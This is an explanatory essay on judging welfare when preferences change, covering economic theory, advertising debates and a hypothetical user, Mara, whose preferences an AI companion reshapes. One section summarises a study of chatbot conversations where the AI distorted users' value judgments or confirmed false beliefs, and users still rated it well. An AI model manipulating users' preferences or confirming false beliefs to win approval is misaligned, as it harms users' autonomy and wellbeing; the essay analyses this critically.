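# Judging Welfare When an AI System Changes What a Person Wants

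## What does a welfare judgment assume about preferences?

Welfare economics compares outcomes by how well off they leave people. Welfare economists advise on taxes, railways, trade rules and hospital budgets, so they need a way to tell whether one outcome is better for a person than another. They mostly go by the person's own preferences, meaning how she ranks the outcomes (older economists wrote of her "tastes"). If she prefers the town with the new railway to the town without it, they count the railway as making her better off.

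This method gives no clear answer when the outcome also changes her preferences. She may rank the railway low before anyone builds it and high after ten years of riding it. An economist could then go by her earlier preferences, by her later ones, by both where they agree, or by some standard above both. The choice used to matter mainly for slow influences such as habit, schooling and advertising. It now also matters for AI recommenders, chatbots and companions, because these systems can change a person's preferences while satisfying them.

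### From "she prefers it" to "it is better for her"

The usual reasoning has two steps. An economist who sees a commuter take the train when she could have taken the bus infers that she prefers the train, and then that the train is better for her. Some economists combine the steps. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2011) cites a formulation by Gul and Pesendorfer under which one policy is better for a person than another exactly when she would choose it, given the chance.

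The attraction is that the economist does not have to decide what is good for people. von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, uses the term "normative individualism" for this stance: individuals' preferences alone supply the measure of how well an economy performs, and nobody passes a collective judgment on the worth of opera or beer. (Questions of fair distribution still need one, as he admits.)

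Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks the second step fails. It would work if "preference" meant a ranking by expected benefit to oneself, and if people's expectations were correct. But economists use the word for a person's total comparative evaluation, in which everything she cares about counts. A nurse may prefer to stay at her post during an epidemic without believing that it is good for her. Hausman and McPherson (2009) add in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that even someone who cares only about her own interest can prefer what is worse for her because she has the facts wrong. They conclude that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences, and that cost-benefit analysis, which estimates welfare from what people would pay, appears to rest on a mistaken theory.

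Defenders of the standard usually fall back on informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. This resolves the case of the useless medicine. It helps much less when a person's preferences change, since she could know all the facts both before and after the change and still rank the outcomes differently.

*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* draws a more relevant distinction here, between theories on which satisfying a preference constitutes welfare and the view that it is only evidence of welfare. Suppose someone alters a woman's preferences so that she now wants what she is going to get anyway. If satisfaction constitutes welfare, he has some claim to have benefited her. If it is only evidence, he may just have made her preferences a less reliable guide to her welfare, and an economist should ask how far to trust them. Neither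 theory alone determines whether the economist should use her sincere ranking from before the change or the one from after it.

### Order, size and the Pareto improvement

Economists use a utility function to represent a person's ranking of outcomes with numbers, giving higher numbers to the outcomes the person prefers. If utility is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters. For a commuter who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 300, 2 and 1. If utility is cardinal, the relative sizes of the differences also matter, so we can compare how much she gains by moving from walking to the bus with how much she gains by moving from the bus to the train.

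According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto supported the ordinal approach that economists favor by arguing that nobody had an accurate procedure for measuring pleasure on a cardinal scale. He concluded that social scientists should use only ordinal comparisons. In 1934, Hicks and Allen went further and wanted to remove cardinal utility from economics altogether.

It later came back through choices between gambles. If the commuter is indifferent between the bus for certain and a coin toss between the train and walking, the bus lies halfway between the other two on her scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over gambles that meet four conditions fix a utility function up to a "positive affine transformation". This means that one can multiply all the numbers by any positive constant and add any constant, and the function still represents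 the same preferences. The ratios between the gaps on her scale are now meaningful, but the unit and the zero point remain arbitrary. So, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* points out, these functions alone do not allow anyone to compare one person's utility with another's.

The Pareto criterion avoids comparing one person's gain with another's. A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one person prefers the result and nobody prefers things as they were. If two workers swap shifts, both like the new arrangement better, and no colleague minds, the swap is a Pareto improvement, and the economist doesn't need to judge which of them gained more. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no Pareto improvement on it is available. The criterion needs only a ranking of the outcomes from each person. Economists call the list of these rankings a preference profile,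 and a change counts as a Pareto improvement only relative to a stated profile.

### The measuring rod

When preferences stay fixed, it doesn't matter when the economist collected the profile. The workers have the same rankings on Monday, before the swap, as on Friday, after it, so the economist can use one set of rankings to judge both situations. Much of welfare economics relies on this unstated assumption. The usual account of gains from trade, for example, uses one unchanging set of rankings to compare what people hold before and after an exchange.

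Economists call preferences endogenous when they depend on the economic arrangements they are used to judge. It then matters which date's preferences are used. Von Weizsäcker compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length varies with the length of the table. One can still read off a number, but it no longer gives the table's length in any straightforward sense.

He illustrates the resulting problem with two baskets of goods, A and B. A person whose preferences have adjusted to A may prefer A to B, but once they have adjusted to B she may prefer B to A, so it is unclear which is better for her. He suspects that economists have held on so stubbornly to the assumption of fixed preferences because they saw no way to give it up and keep normative individualism. His solution, which rests on theorems about how preferences change, is that changing preferences may still be a useful measure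 of welfare to someone who knows how they change.

### New facts, new circumstances and new tastes

Many apparent changes of preference do not pose this problem. For example, a man who has always ordered the prawn curry stops when his doctor finds that he is allergic to prawns. His ranking of dishes has changed because his beliefs about prawns have changed, but he still wants to stay well. Philosophers call his wish to stay well a fundamental preference and his ranking of dishes a derived one, because the ranking follows from that wish and his beliefs. An economist can use the wish to judge his welfare both before and after the diagnosis.

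A change in circumstances can also look like a change in preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. If she buys wood in January and bricks in June, her preferences about warmth and shelter may have stayed the same while her intended use changed.

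A real change of preference is a change in a person's fundamental ranking. It is not always easy to distinguish from a response to new information, because information can cause such a change without justifying it. News of a death may leave a sociable man with no wish for company, even though none of his earlier preferences, combined with the news, would give him a reason for the new attitude. So a source that made only true statements could still change someone's tastes. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2008) compares three formal models. In one, every change comes from new information. In another, the agent's prior beliefs can also shift, and in the most general, her fundamental desires can change as well.

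*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) argues that economists hardly ever need that last possibility, a change in tastes. The title is the old maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker reinterpreted it to mean that people don't argue about tastes for the same reason they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everybody. When behaviour changes, they advised economists to look for a change in incomes or prices, including shadow prices, which no shop displays.

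Stigler and Becker do this by treating a household as a small producer. It uses market goods, time and skill to make the "commodities" people want, such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music. A listener's enjoyment of music depends on the hours she spends and on her accumulated skill in listening, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. Past listening builds up that capital, so each hour yields more enjoyment and the effective cost of a unit of enjoyment falls. She therefore consumes more of it, although her utility function, defined over enjoyment and everything else, has not changed. Past heroin use runs down the capital, which raises the effective cost of euphoria. If the user's demand for euphoria barely responds to that cost, he takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

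Advertising was the hardest case, since John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that its central function was to create desires. Stigler and Becker replied that it changes prices. Suppose a jar of skin cream costs 10 and a buyer believes that it gives one unit of whatever she wants from it. If an advertisement persuades her that it gives two, she sees the cost per unit drop from 10 to 5 and buys more, though her tastes haven't changed.

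This is useful advice for researchers, because people often write "her tastes changed" when they have stopped looking for an explanation. The authors did not claim to have proved that tastes are fixed. They presented this as a hypothesis about the world and asked readers to judge it by how much it explained. But fitting the behaviour is weak evidence that tastes did not change, because an inventive economist can nearly always find some unobserved stock of capital that would produce the same purchases. Such a stock can be as ad hoc as the change of taste it replaces. Heroin also acts on the brain, which produces the desire for it, so it is odd to insist that only the cost of euphoria has changed.

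The bigger gap concerns welfare. Stigler and Becker say that the household's belief about an advertised product may be correct or incorrect, and their model predicts the same sales either way. If the cream does nothing new, the fall in price from 10 to 5 happened only in the buyer's mind, and we should not count it as a gain to her. Von Weizsäcker takes their argument to show that one can explain behaviour without the concept of preference. In his view, economists need the concept for normative work, where it represents people's free choices and where successful predictions do not settle the questions being asked.

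### Mara and the AI companion

AI makes the old problem pressing because the same system can both serve a person's preferences and shape them. A conversational system can adjust to one person's replies every day, whereas an advertiser in 1977 sent one message to millions of people and waited for the sales figures. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, observes that AI systems can persuade, personalise and rearrange people's options while responding to their choices, and may become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) traces the problem to the First Welfare Theorem, which says that competitive markets reach Pareto-efficient outcomes under certain conditions. The classical theorem separates people, who choose and whose preferences define welfare, from mere instruments. A system that acts for people and also shapes their preferences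 does not fit this division. A later paper on the Second Welfare Theorem, also called *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), lists persuasion, manipulation and training among the ways AI may alter preferences. These are theoretical works about economies with far more capable AI, and they do not measure how much present systems influence people, though researchers have begun to look for such influence in records of real chatbot use.

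For example, suppose Mara spends F evenings with friends each month and has C sessions with an AI companion, a chatbot for conversation and company. Her utility is initially 2F + C, so she would give up two sessions for one more evening. After the system influences her, her utility is F + 2C, and she would give up two evenings for one more session. She has 12 evenings and 4 sessions in outcome S, and 5 evenings and 12 sessions in outcome T.

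| Utility function | S (F 12, C 4) | T (F 5, C 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier: 2F + C | 28 | 22 |
| Later: F + 2C | 20 | 29 |
| Later, halved: ½F + C | 10 | 14.5 |
| Later, doubled: 2F + 4C | 40 | 58 |

By Mara's earlier preferences S is better, 28 to 22. By her later preferences T is better, 29 to 20. We can't conclude that the whole episode has left her slightly better off just because T scores 29 by her later tastes and S scored 28 by her earlier ones. If we halve the later scale, all her choices stay the same, so she still prefers T to S and would still trade two evenings for one session. But T now scores 14.5, well below 28. Considering her choices between gambles would not make the scores comparable, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also allows the scale to be halved. Comparing the gaps between scores has the same problem. Her later preference for T, by 9 points, looks stronger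 than her earlier preference for S, by 6, but halving the later scale reduces the 9 to 4.5. This difficulty arises again for theorists who treat the earlier and the later Mara as two separate people.

Stigler and Becker might object that Mara's tastes never changed. Suppose she always wanted one thing, companionship, which she produces from evenings with friends and sessions with the companion. Her welfare can then be measured on a single scale, and the result depends on how that production changed. Perhaps evenings still yield 2 units each, while sessions have gone from 1 unit to 4 because the companion has learned about her. Then the doubled row is right, and she has gone from 28 to 58. Or perhaps sessions still yield 1 unit, while evenings now yield half a unit instead of 2 because she has become worse at being with her friends. Then the halved row is right, and she has gone from 28 to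 14.5.

Mara would make the same choices in both cases, so an economist who watched her every month could not tell the gain from the loss. Assuming that her tastes are fixed only restates the question in terms that cannot be settled by observing her choices. Her choices show only that she ranked S above T before the influence and T above S after it.

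## Should outcomes be judged by the earlier or the later preferences?

The easiest way to settle Mara's case is to always judge outcomes by the preferences a person held at one date, either the earlier or the later. S, the outcome with more evenings among friends, is better than T by her earlier preferences but worse by her later ones. There is a good argument for each date, but either choice has results in ordinary cases that hardly anyone would accept.

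### Approval that nobody can manufacture

The argument for using the earlier preferences is that the influence being judged did not shape them. The company that runs Mara's companion can't change what she wanted before she started using it.

It can alter her later preferences, and a modest change is enough to reverse her ranking of S and T. Write her utility as F + wC, where w is the number of evenings she would give up for one more session. At the start w is ½, since F + ½C gives the same ranking as 2F + C. S (12 evenings, 4 sessions) scores 12 + 4w and T (5 evenings, 12 sessions) scores 5 + 12w, so she prefers T once w exceeds 7/8. If w reaches 2, as in the original example, she will even prefer a month with no evenings and 11 sessions to S, by 22 to 20. If w is high enough, she will prefer any outcome with more than 4 sessions to S, however few evenings it leaves her.

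If regulators go by users' later preferences, a company can get a favorable judgment just by raising w, which wouldn't help if they went by what users wanted before signing up. Similarly, a mother whose son has joined a cult is not reassured to hear that he has never been so sure of anything, because cults produce that certainty in their members.

This protection depends on finding a date before the influence began. If Mara had talked to AI companions since she was nine, they might have helped form all her adult preferences. A company can also influence users before asking what they want, for instance by recording their "initial" preferences at the end of a free trial month.

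### Education, recovery and wishes that have died

An economist who always judged outcomes by people's earlier preferences would have to call many good changes harmful. A ten-year-old boy prefers video games to reading, and his school turns him into a reader. A drinker prefers drink to anything a sober life could offer him, goes through a treatment he never asked for, and is glad to be sober. A man who wants no foreigners on his street gets to know the foreign family next door and loses his prejudice.

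The boy may always have wanted an interesting life and not known that books would give him one. If so, he learned a fact and his fundamental preferences stayed the same. But the company could make the same argument about Mara, that she always wanted companionship and didn't know a chatbot would provide it. Anyone who accepts this argument about the boy but rejects it about Mara needs a reason, and can't find one in the earlier preferences of either.

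The economist Herbert Gintis made education the test case in his 1974 article *Welfare Criteria with Endogenous Preferences*. Schooling changes what people want as well as what they can do, so economists cannot evaluate it properly with a criterion that treats preferences as fixed. The conventional method treats schooling as an investment and compares its cost with the extra wages it brings. Suppose a course costs 100 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by 90. That is a loss of 10 by the conventional method, but the course also leaves her with a love of music that she would not give up for 50. The course was well worth its cost by her later preferences, but not by her earlier ones, which put no value on music.

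Education does not clearly support judging outcomes by the later preferences, as Gintis's own work shows. In *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976), he and Samuel Bowles argued that American schools prepare working-class children for subordinate jobs by accustoming them to taking orders. A school that did this thoroughly would produce adults who were content with such jobs and who might approve of their schooling as warmly as the music lover approves of hers.

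Earlier preferences also go out of date. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If he has come to hate roller coasters by forty-nine, hardly anyone would say he should ride one because he wanted to at six. Similarly, suppose Mara's old friends have moved abroad and she has spent five contented years with the companion. Someone who cut off her sessions now, because she would have wanted that five years ago, would be acting on a preference she no longer holds.

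Whether the company benefited Mara by changing her is a separate question from what to give her today, so an economist can use her earlier preferences to judge what the company did and still consult her present ones when deciding how she should spend next month. This distinction resolves the roller coaster case, but not the school or the alcohol treatment, where people disagree about whether the influence itself was good.

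### The person who has to live with it

The later preferences belong to the person who will live with the outcome. If T comes about, the later Mara will be the one who spends 12 sessions a month with the companion and enjoys them or is bored by them. She also knows more than the earlier Mara, who had to guess what the companion would be like, because she has tried it and still remembers her evenings with friends.

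John Stuart Mill relied on this kind of experience in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To find out which of two pleasures is more valuable, he proposed asking people who know both which they prefer. The test works if experience informs their judgment without damaging it. Mill knew that this could fail. He thought the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily, and that people who had lost it would take to lower pleasures because they could no longer enjoy anything else. If the companion has made Mara worse at being with her friends, she still knows both pleasures, but she is comparing her sessions with worse evenings than she used to have.

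The arithmetic with w also shows that judging outcomes by later preferences is circular. Any influence strong enough to win a person's approval counts as beneficial by that standard, whatever else it has done to her. The standard doesn't distinguish a good teacher from a skilled manipulator, since both leave people glad they changed.

### Sour grapes

In that example the company had to make the sessions more attractive to win approval. A company can also win approval by taking things away, because people sometimes lower their preferences to fit what is available, usually without noticing. Such lowered preferences are called sour-grapes preferences, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster asked why anyone should judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants if the arrangements have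 already lowered those wants.

Suppose Mara's friends stop calling, and she now spends 2 evenings a month with friends instead of 12 but still has 4 sessions. By her earlier utility function, 2F + C, her score has fallen from 28 to 8. To spare herself the disappointment, she stops caring about these evenings, so her utility becomes C. By this function, she scores 4 whether she has 12 evenings or 2. If the company then gives her one extra session, she scores 5, and an economist who uses her later preferences will report that she is better off than when she had 12 evenings with friends.

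Amartya Sen raised the same worry about poverty. He argued that people who have had very little for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what they have some chance of getting. He often cited a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In that survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned not to complain, not because they were healthier.

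Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), extended the point to earlier preferences. Unlike Elster's fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave them up, some of the women she describes had never wanted more than they had. Undernourished women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh did not consider themselves undernourished until they learned about nutrition from a government programme. If a person has adapted to deprivation since childhood, an economist who goes back to her earlier preferences will find the same low expectations. Sen and Nussbaum therefore look at what people are able to do and be, such as eating enough, staying healthy and taking part in public life.

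One problem with this approach is that it lets outsiders overrule people who say they are content. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009) objected to dismissing disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. Many disabled people know something about their lives that a nondisabled observer doesn't, so an observer who assumes their satisfaction is sour grapes may be wrong about the facts. Elster himself suggested checking whether the preference reverses when the option becomes available again, which tests how the preference arose rather than when the person held it.

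### What the advertising debate settled

Economists have had a similar argument about advertising. Steedman observes in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* that the standard theory of exchange ignores traders who spend resources on changing other traders' preferences, though businesses do so every day. In 1928 Dorothea Braithwaite judged a monopolist's advertising by the tastes buyers had before they saw it. She found that, by that standard, advertising that makes people want more of a product can leave them better off only if it also lowers the price.

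Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the choice between earlier and later tastes might not matter. They evaluated advertising that changes tastes, first by the buyers' original tastes and then by their new ones, counting the firm's profit as well as the buyers' gains and losses. In a wide range of circumstances, the market produced too much advertising even by the tastes that the advertising had created.

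Suppose, for example, that a firm is the only maker of a skin cream, and each jar costs it 2 to produce. Before any campaign, it can sell q jars at a price of 10 − q each, with jars, profits and the campaign's cost all counted in thousands. Its most profitable choice is to sell 4 jars at 6, for a profit of 16. A campaign that costs 8 makes people willing to pay 2 more for every jar, so the firm can now sell q jars at 12 − q each. Its best choice becomes 5 jars at 7, for a profit of 25, or 17 after paying for the campaign. The campaign has therefore raised its profit by 1.

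The buyers pay 1 more on each of the 4 jars they were already buying, which costs them 4. They also buy a fifth jar at 7. By their earlier tastes that jar is worth 5.5 (the average of 6 and 5, because the price they would pay falls from 6 to 5 over that jar), so they lose another 1.5. By their later tastes it is worth 7.5, so they gain 0.5 on it.

| Tastes used | Buyers | Firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
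| Earlier tastes throughout | −5.5 | +1 | −4.5 |
| Later tastes throughout | −3.5 | +1 | −2.5 |
| Earlier tastes before the campaign, later tastes after it | +4.5 | +1 | +5.5 |

The first two rows follow Dixit and Norman's method, and both totals are negative for a reason that applies beyond this example. Part of the firm's extra profit comes from charging more for jars that people were already buying, which is only a transfer from buyers to the firm. Without this transfer, the change in total welfare from a small campaign is roughly the change in profit minus the old quantity times the rise in price. A firm that maximises profit will keep advertising until a little more would add nothing to its profit. At that point, the formula gives a loss whenever that extra advertising raises the price. Using the earlier or the later tastes makes almost no difference, because the choice affects only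 the value of the few extra jars.

An economist can therefore sometimes condemn an influence without choosing between the earlier and later preferences, because the outcome is worse by both. John Harsanyi had already based a criterion on this kind of agreement in the 1950s. But Dixit and Norman's result depends on advertising raising the price, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. They also found that where firms compete, advertising can be excessive even if prices fall, because each firm spends money to take customers from the others.

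Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that this left out the direct effect of advertising on the buyers. People may enjoy the advertised cream more, in which case they gain on the first 4 jars as well as the fifth. The last row of the table includes this gain. The buyers' surplus (what the jars were worth to them minus what they paid) was 8 before the campaign, judged by their earlier tastes, and 12.5 afterwards, judged by their later tastes. Counted this way, the campaign produces a gain of 5.5 instead of a loss of 2.5. The difference of 8 comes entirely from the first 4 jars, each of which is now worth 2 more to the buyers.

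Dixit and Norman's two-page reply (1979), also headed *Advertising and Welfare*, appeared in the same issue. Their original method already contained an answer, since it uses the same tastes to value what people have before and after the campaign. The last row of the table subtracts a value measured by earlier tastes from one measured by later tastes, which we could not do with Mara's scores of 28 and 29. Using money makes the subtraction look more respectable but doesn't remove the difficulty. People may pay 2 more for a jar because the cream now gives them more pleasure, or because the campaign has made them ashamed of their skin and everything else they could buy gives them less. Their demand for the cream can rise by the same amount in either case.

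Still, Fisher and McGowan identified a possible benefit that Dixit and Norman's calculation could not measure. If advertising makes people enjoy what they already have, it does them some good, but no comparison that holds tastes fixed can measure that good. The same is true of the music lover's education. Judging by her later tastes, we can conclude that concerts are good for her, but not how much better her life is than if she had never learned to like them.

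A year later, in another comment, *Advertising and Welfare*, Shapiro (1980) found a fault in the calculation by later tastes. Dixit and Norman had assumed that the people who would value the goods most after the campaign already had them before it. This is always true with one consumer but can easily be false with two. Suppose a shop has one jar of cream. Ann would pay 6 for it and Ben 5, so Ann buys it. After a campaign, Ann would still pay 6 but Ben would pay 9, so Ben buys it. Because one jar is sold both before and after, Dixit and Norman's method counts only the cost of the campaign as a change. But by the later tastes, moving the jar from Ann to Ben is a gain of 3, and by the earlier tastes it is a loss of 1. The agreement between judgments by earlier and later tastes disappears once the influence affects people differently, as a personalised AI system's would.

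### Advertising as something people consume

In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, Becker and Murphy (1993) tried to avoid choosing between earlier and later preferences. According to Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker thought economists had treated consumers' preferences as either too stable or too easily manipulated. He and Murphy kept tastes fixed, as he had done earlier with Stigler, and treated advertisements as one of the things people have tastes about. A person's "metautility function" ranks combinations of advertisements and products. An advertisement raises demand for a product because the two are complements, just as a good sauce raises demand for pasta.

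This allows an economist to say that an advertisement harmed someone who bought the product and was glad to have it. Suppose a woman's situation is worth 10 to her with her old shoes and 12 with a new pair that costs 3 (in the same units). The new pair would add only 2, so she keeps the old ones. Then she sees an advertisement that makes her old shoes look shabby, and her situation is now worth 6 with the old pair and 11 with the new. The new shoes add 5, so she buys them and ends up at 11 − 3 = 8. She is right to buy at that point, since 8 is better than 6, but she would have been at 10 if she had never seen the advertisement. A more pleasant advertisement might leave her situation worth 10 with the old shoes and make it worth 14 with the new ones. She would buy those too and end up at 11, so the sale alone doesn't show whether an advertisement harmed her.

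Becker and Murphy proposed to separate such cases by what people would pay. If an advertisement is a good, people will pay to see it, and if it is a bad, someone has to pay them to see it. Television companies compensate viewers with programmes. Becker and Murphy concluded that there may be too much or too little advertising, depending on several variables, and that a monopolist may produce too little of the pleasant kind because it can't collect all the benefit its customers get. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, accepted the test but concluded that most of what we call advertising is a bad. He added that an advertisement works just as well if it makes people discontented with what they own or lowers their opinion of rival products.

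I think it is easy to overlook how much the payment test assumes.

Putting a price on an advertisement requires that people know what it will do to them and can decline to see it, which they can't do with a poster on a passing bus. Most importantly, their ranking of advertisements and products has to stay fixed. The woman with the shabby shoes always thought 10 was better than 8, but Mara's ranking may well have changed. Before she met the companion, she might have paid to avoid coming to prefer it to her friends, and a year later she might pay to keep that preference. If the influence also changes how she ranks influences, her willingness to pay depends on when the economist asks, so he still has to choose which date to use.

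### Later approval in real chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what users of a chatbot approve of. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. One model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. On a test set, over 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

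They looked for three ways in which a conversation might leave someone less in charge of her life: false beliefs, actions that don't fit her values, and distorted value judgments. The last, which is closest to Mara's case, happens when the AI shifts a user's sense of what is right, good or important away from her own values. Those values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for distortion, based on how much the user let the AI judge for her. A conversation counted as mild if the user asked once whether it had been wrong to stop answering someone after three dates and the AI gave a blunt verdict. It counted as moderate if she regularly used the AI to settle what was right, or if the AI told her with great confidence to give up art for engineering because her parents were right. It counted as severe if she systematically let the AI's values replace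 her own, for example by asking about divorce, children, work and politics and adding, "I trust your judgment more than my own on these things."

The exclusions matter as much as the definition, because a careless coder could mistake every change of mind for damage. Sharma and colleagues excluded teaching, practice for difficult conversations, and what they called "genuine exploration with integration", where a user works through a question and makes the answer her own. In one example, a user spends ten messages on how to help a friend in an abusive relationship. The AI keeps asking what matters to her, and she reaches her own conclusion. They also excluded reassurance in a crisis and cases where the AI only endorsed a value judgment the user had already made, and they treated repeated pushback as a sign that the user was still thinking for herself.

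Under these rules, the researchers judge the user's values by how she arrived at them, rather than by comparing her values before and after the conversation. They could therefore count a large change of values as healthy and a small one as distorted, which they could not do from her earlier or later preferences alone.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. In conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted value judgments, users nearly always asked for the verdicts and rarely argued with them.

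The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of the conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but no distorted value judgments. Finding none is weak evidence, because they could recognise such a case only if the user showed some recognition of it in the same conversation. They would miss a user who regretted it a month later and, more importantly here, a user whose values had shifted so completely that she had nothing to regret.

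The user ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, in which people had chosen to give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, including distorted value judgments, got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. In conversations with signs of actual distortion, the share was below average when users' value judgments or actions had been distorted and above average when their beliefs had been.

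The low ratings are only weak support for relying on the later preferences, even though people seem to notice when an AI has led them away from their values and to mark it down. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret (some wrote "it wasn't me" after sending messages that the AI had drafted), and people who express regret will naturally give poor ratings. The conversations with distorted beliefs are more informative, because the signs there did not depend on regret. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that the AI had confirmed, and most of them went on believing. They also rated the conversations well. These cases involved false beliefs rather than new tastes, but they show that people can be satisfied with a conversation that did them real damage, as long as they don't recognise the damage.

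A company that trains its models on such ratings has reason to worry, though the danger may be smaller than the raw ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like and is used to train AI models. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. This selection did not much change the share of answers that took over the user's judgment. So this preference model did not strongly favour such answers, but it did little to prevent them either.

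These findings don't show that the conversations changed anyone's fundamental preferences, or that the users who approved were worse off. The researchers saw each conversation on its own and didn't know what the users had valued beforehand. Nor did they show the same users a more restrained answer and compare the ratings. They acknowledge that people may simply like to defer to someone on certain questions, and doing so can be sensible, as when a person trusts a doctor. Defenders of the later preferences also have in mind the settled view of someone who has lived with the result for years, and a thumbs up minutes after an answer is a poor substitute for that.

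A better study would record participants' values, randomly assign some participants to use a chatbot that gives verdicts, and interview everyone a year or two later. It could show how much their values had changed and whether they were glad of the change. If the two groups ended up with different values and each preferred its own, the researchers would still have to decide whose values to use to judge which group had done better.

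## Is it enough that earlier and later preferences agree?

An economist doesn't have to choose between a person's earlier and later preferences when both rank the options the same way. Suppose Mara could also have a month P, with 10 evenings among friends and 10 sessions with her AI companion. By her earlier utility function, 2F + C, P scores 30 and S (12 evenings, 4 sessions) scores 28. By her later function, F + 2C, P scores 30 and S scores 20. She prefers P to S under both functions, so an economist can call P better for her.

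Under this rule, the agreement criterion, x is better for a person than y if and only if she ranks x above y by both her earlier preferences (x >ᴱ y) and her later ones (x >ᴸ y). Only the order of the scores within each set of preferences matters, so nobody has to compare scores between the two sets.

P also beats T (5 evenings, 12 sessions), by 30 to 22 and by 30 to 29. The criterion does not rank S against T, because her earlier preferences favour S and her later ones favour T. As long as P is available, an adviser can recommend it without having to choose between the other two. If Mara can only have S or T, the criterion gives him no basis for recommending either.

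### Harsanyi's assumption

According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Harsanyi was the first economist to examine in depth what changing tastes mean for welfare, in *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953). Few economists followed him at first. Many thought the formation of preferences lay outside their subject, and many were convinced that preferences didn't change, or that modeling them as changing would be a mathematical nuisance.

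Harsanyi's notion of welfare needs more than a person's earlier and later rankings. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that it also assumes her utility judgments before and after the change are comparable. An economist can do without this assumption if her earlier and later tastes agree. If they conflict, the assumption would let him ask whether Mara's later preference for T is stronger than her earlier preference for S. But the answer depends on the scale he assumes for her later tastes, and her choices can't determine that scale.

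Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, refuses to make the assumption. He sees no feasible way, in a model without time, to rank two states when a person would prefer whichever one she had adapted to, so he asks whether her situation improves step by step. Harsanyi made the assumption and later tried to justify comparisons through what philosophers now call extended preferences, which are preferences over both what circumstances to be in and whose tastes to have.

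### Which preferences have to agree?

So far Mara has had only two sets of tastes. But a month of P might give her a third set, and a rival company's companion might give her a fourth. An economist applying the agreement criterion has to decide whether those possible tastes count too.

Under the broad version of the criterion, x is better than y only if every preference the person might come to have ranks x higher. Under the narrow version, only the preferences that x and y themselves would induce must rank x higher. The narrow version seems more sensible at first, since someone advising a woman on whether to live in a city or a village would have little reason to ask what she'd want after ten years on the coast.

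However, the narrow version can lead in a circle. Suppose each place would give her the following tastes.

| Place she lives in | Her ranking there, best first |
|---|---|
| City (x) | coast, city, village |
| Village (y) | city, village, coast |
| Coast (z) | village, coast, city |

The adviser compares two places by consulting the tastes she would have in each. Her city tastes and her village tastes both favour the city over the village, so he judges the city better. In the same way, her village and coast tastes both favour the village over the coast, and her coast and city tastes both favour the coast over the city. The three judgements form a cycle, even though the tastes consulted agree in each comparison.

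If she follows this advice, she moves from the city to the coast, from the coast to the village, and from the village back to the city. She wants each move beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. If each move costs 1,000, she spends 3,000 to return to the home and tastes she started with. Von Weizsäcker says he would find it hard to accept such a series of improvements as progress.

The broad version can't produce a cycle like this. If every preference ranks x above y and y above z, then each one also ranks x above z, so z could beat x only if those preferences were themselves circular. But the adviser can no longer rank any two of the three places. Her coast tastes put the village above the city, her city tastes put the coast above the village, and her village tastes put the city above the coast, so the three sets of tastes don't all agree on any pair.

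Tibor Scitovsky described a similar problem in 1941 for people whose tastes stay fixed. Nicholas Kaldor had proposed counting a change as an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers, leaving somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose Ann has two apples and Ben has one pear, and both prefer one of each fruit to two of the same. A change would leave Ann with one apple and Ben with two pears. It passes Kaldor's test because Ben could give his extra pear to Ann. She would then have one of each, and he would still have one pear.

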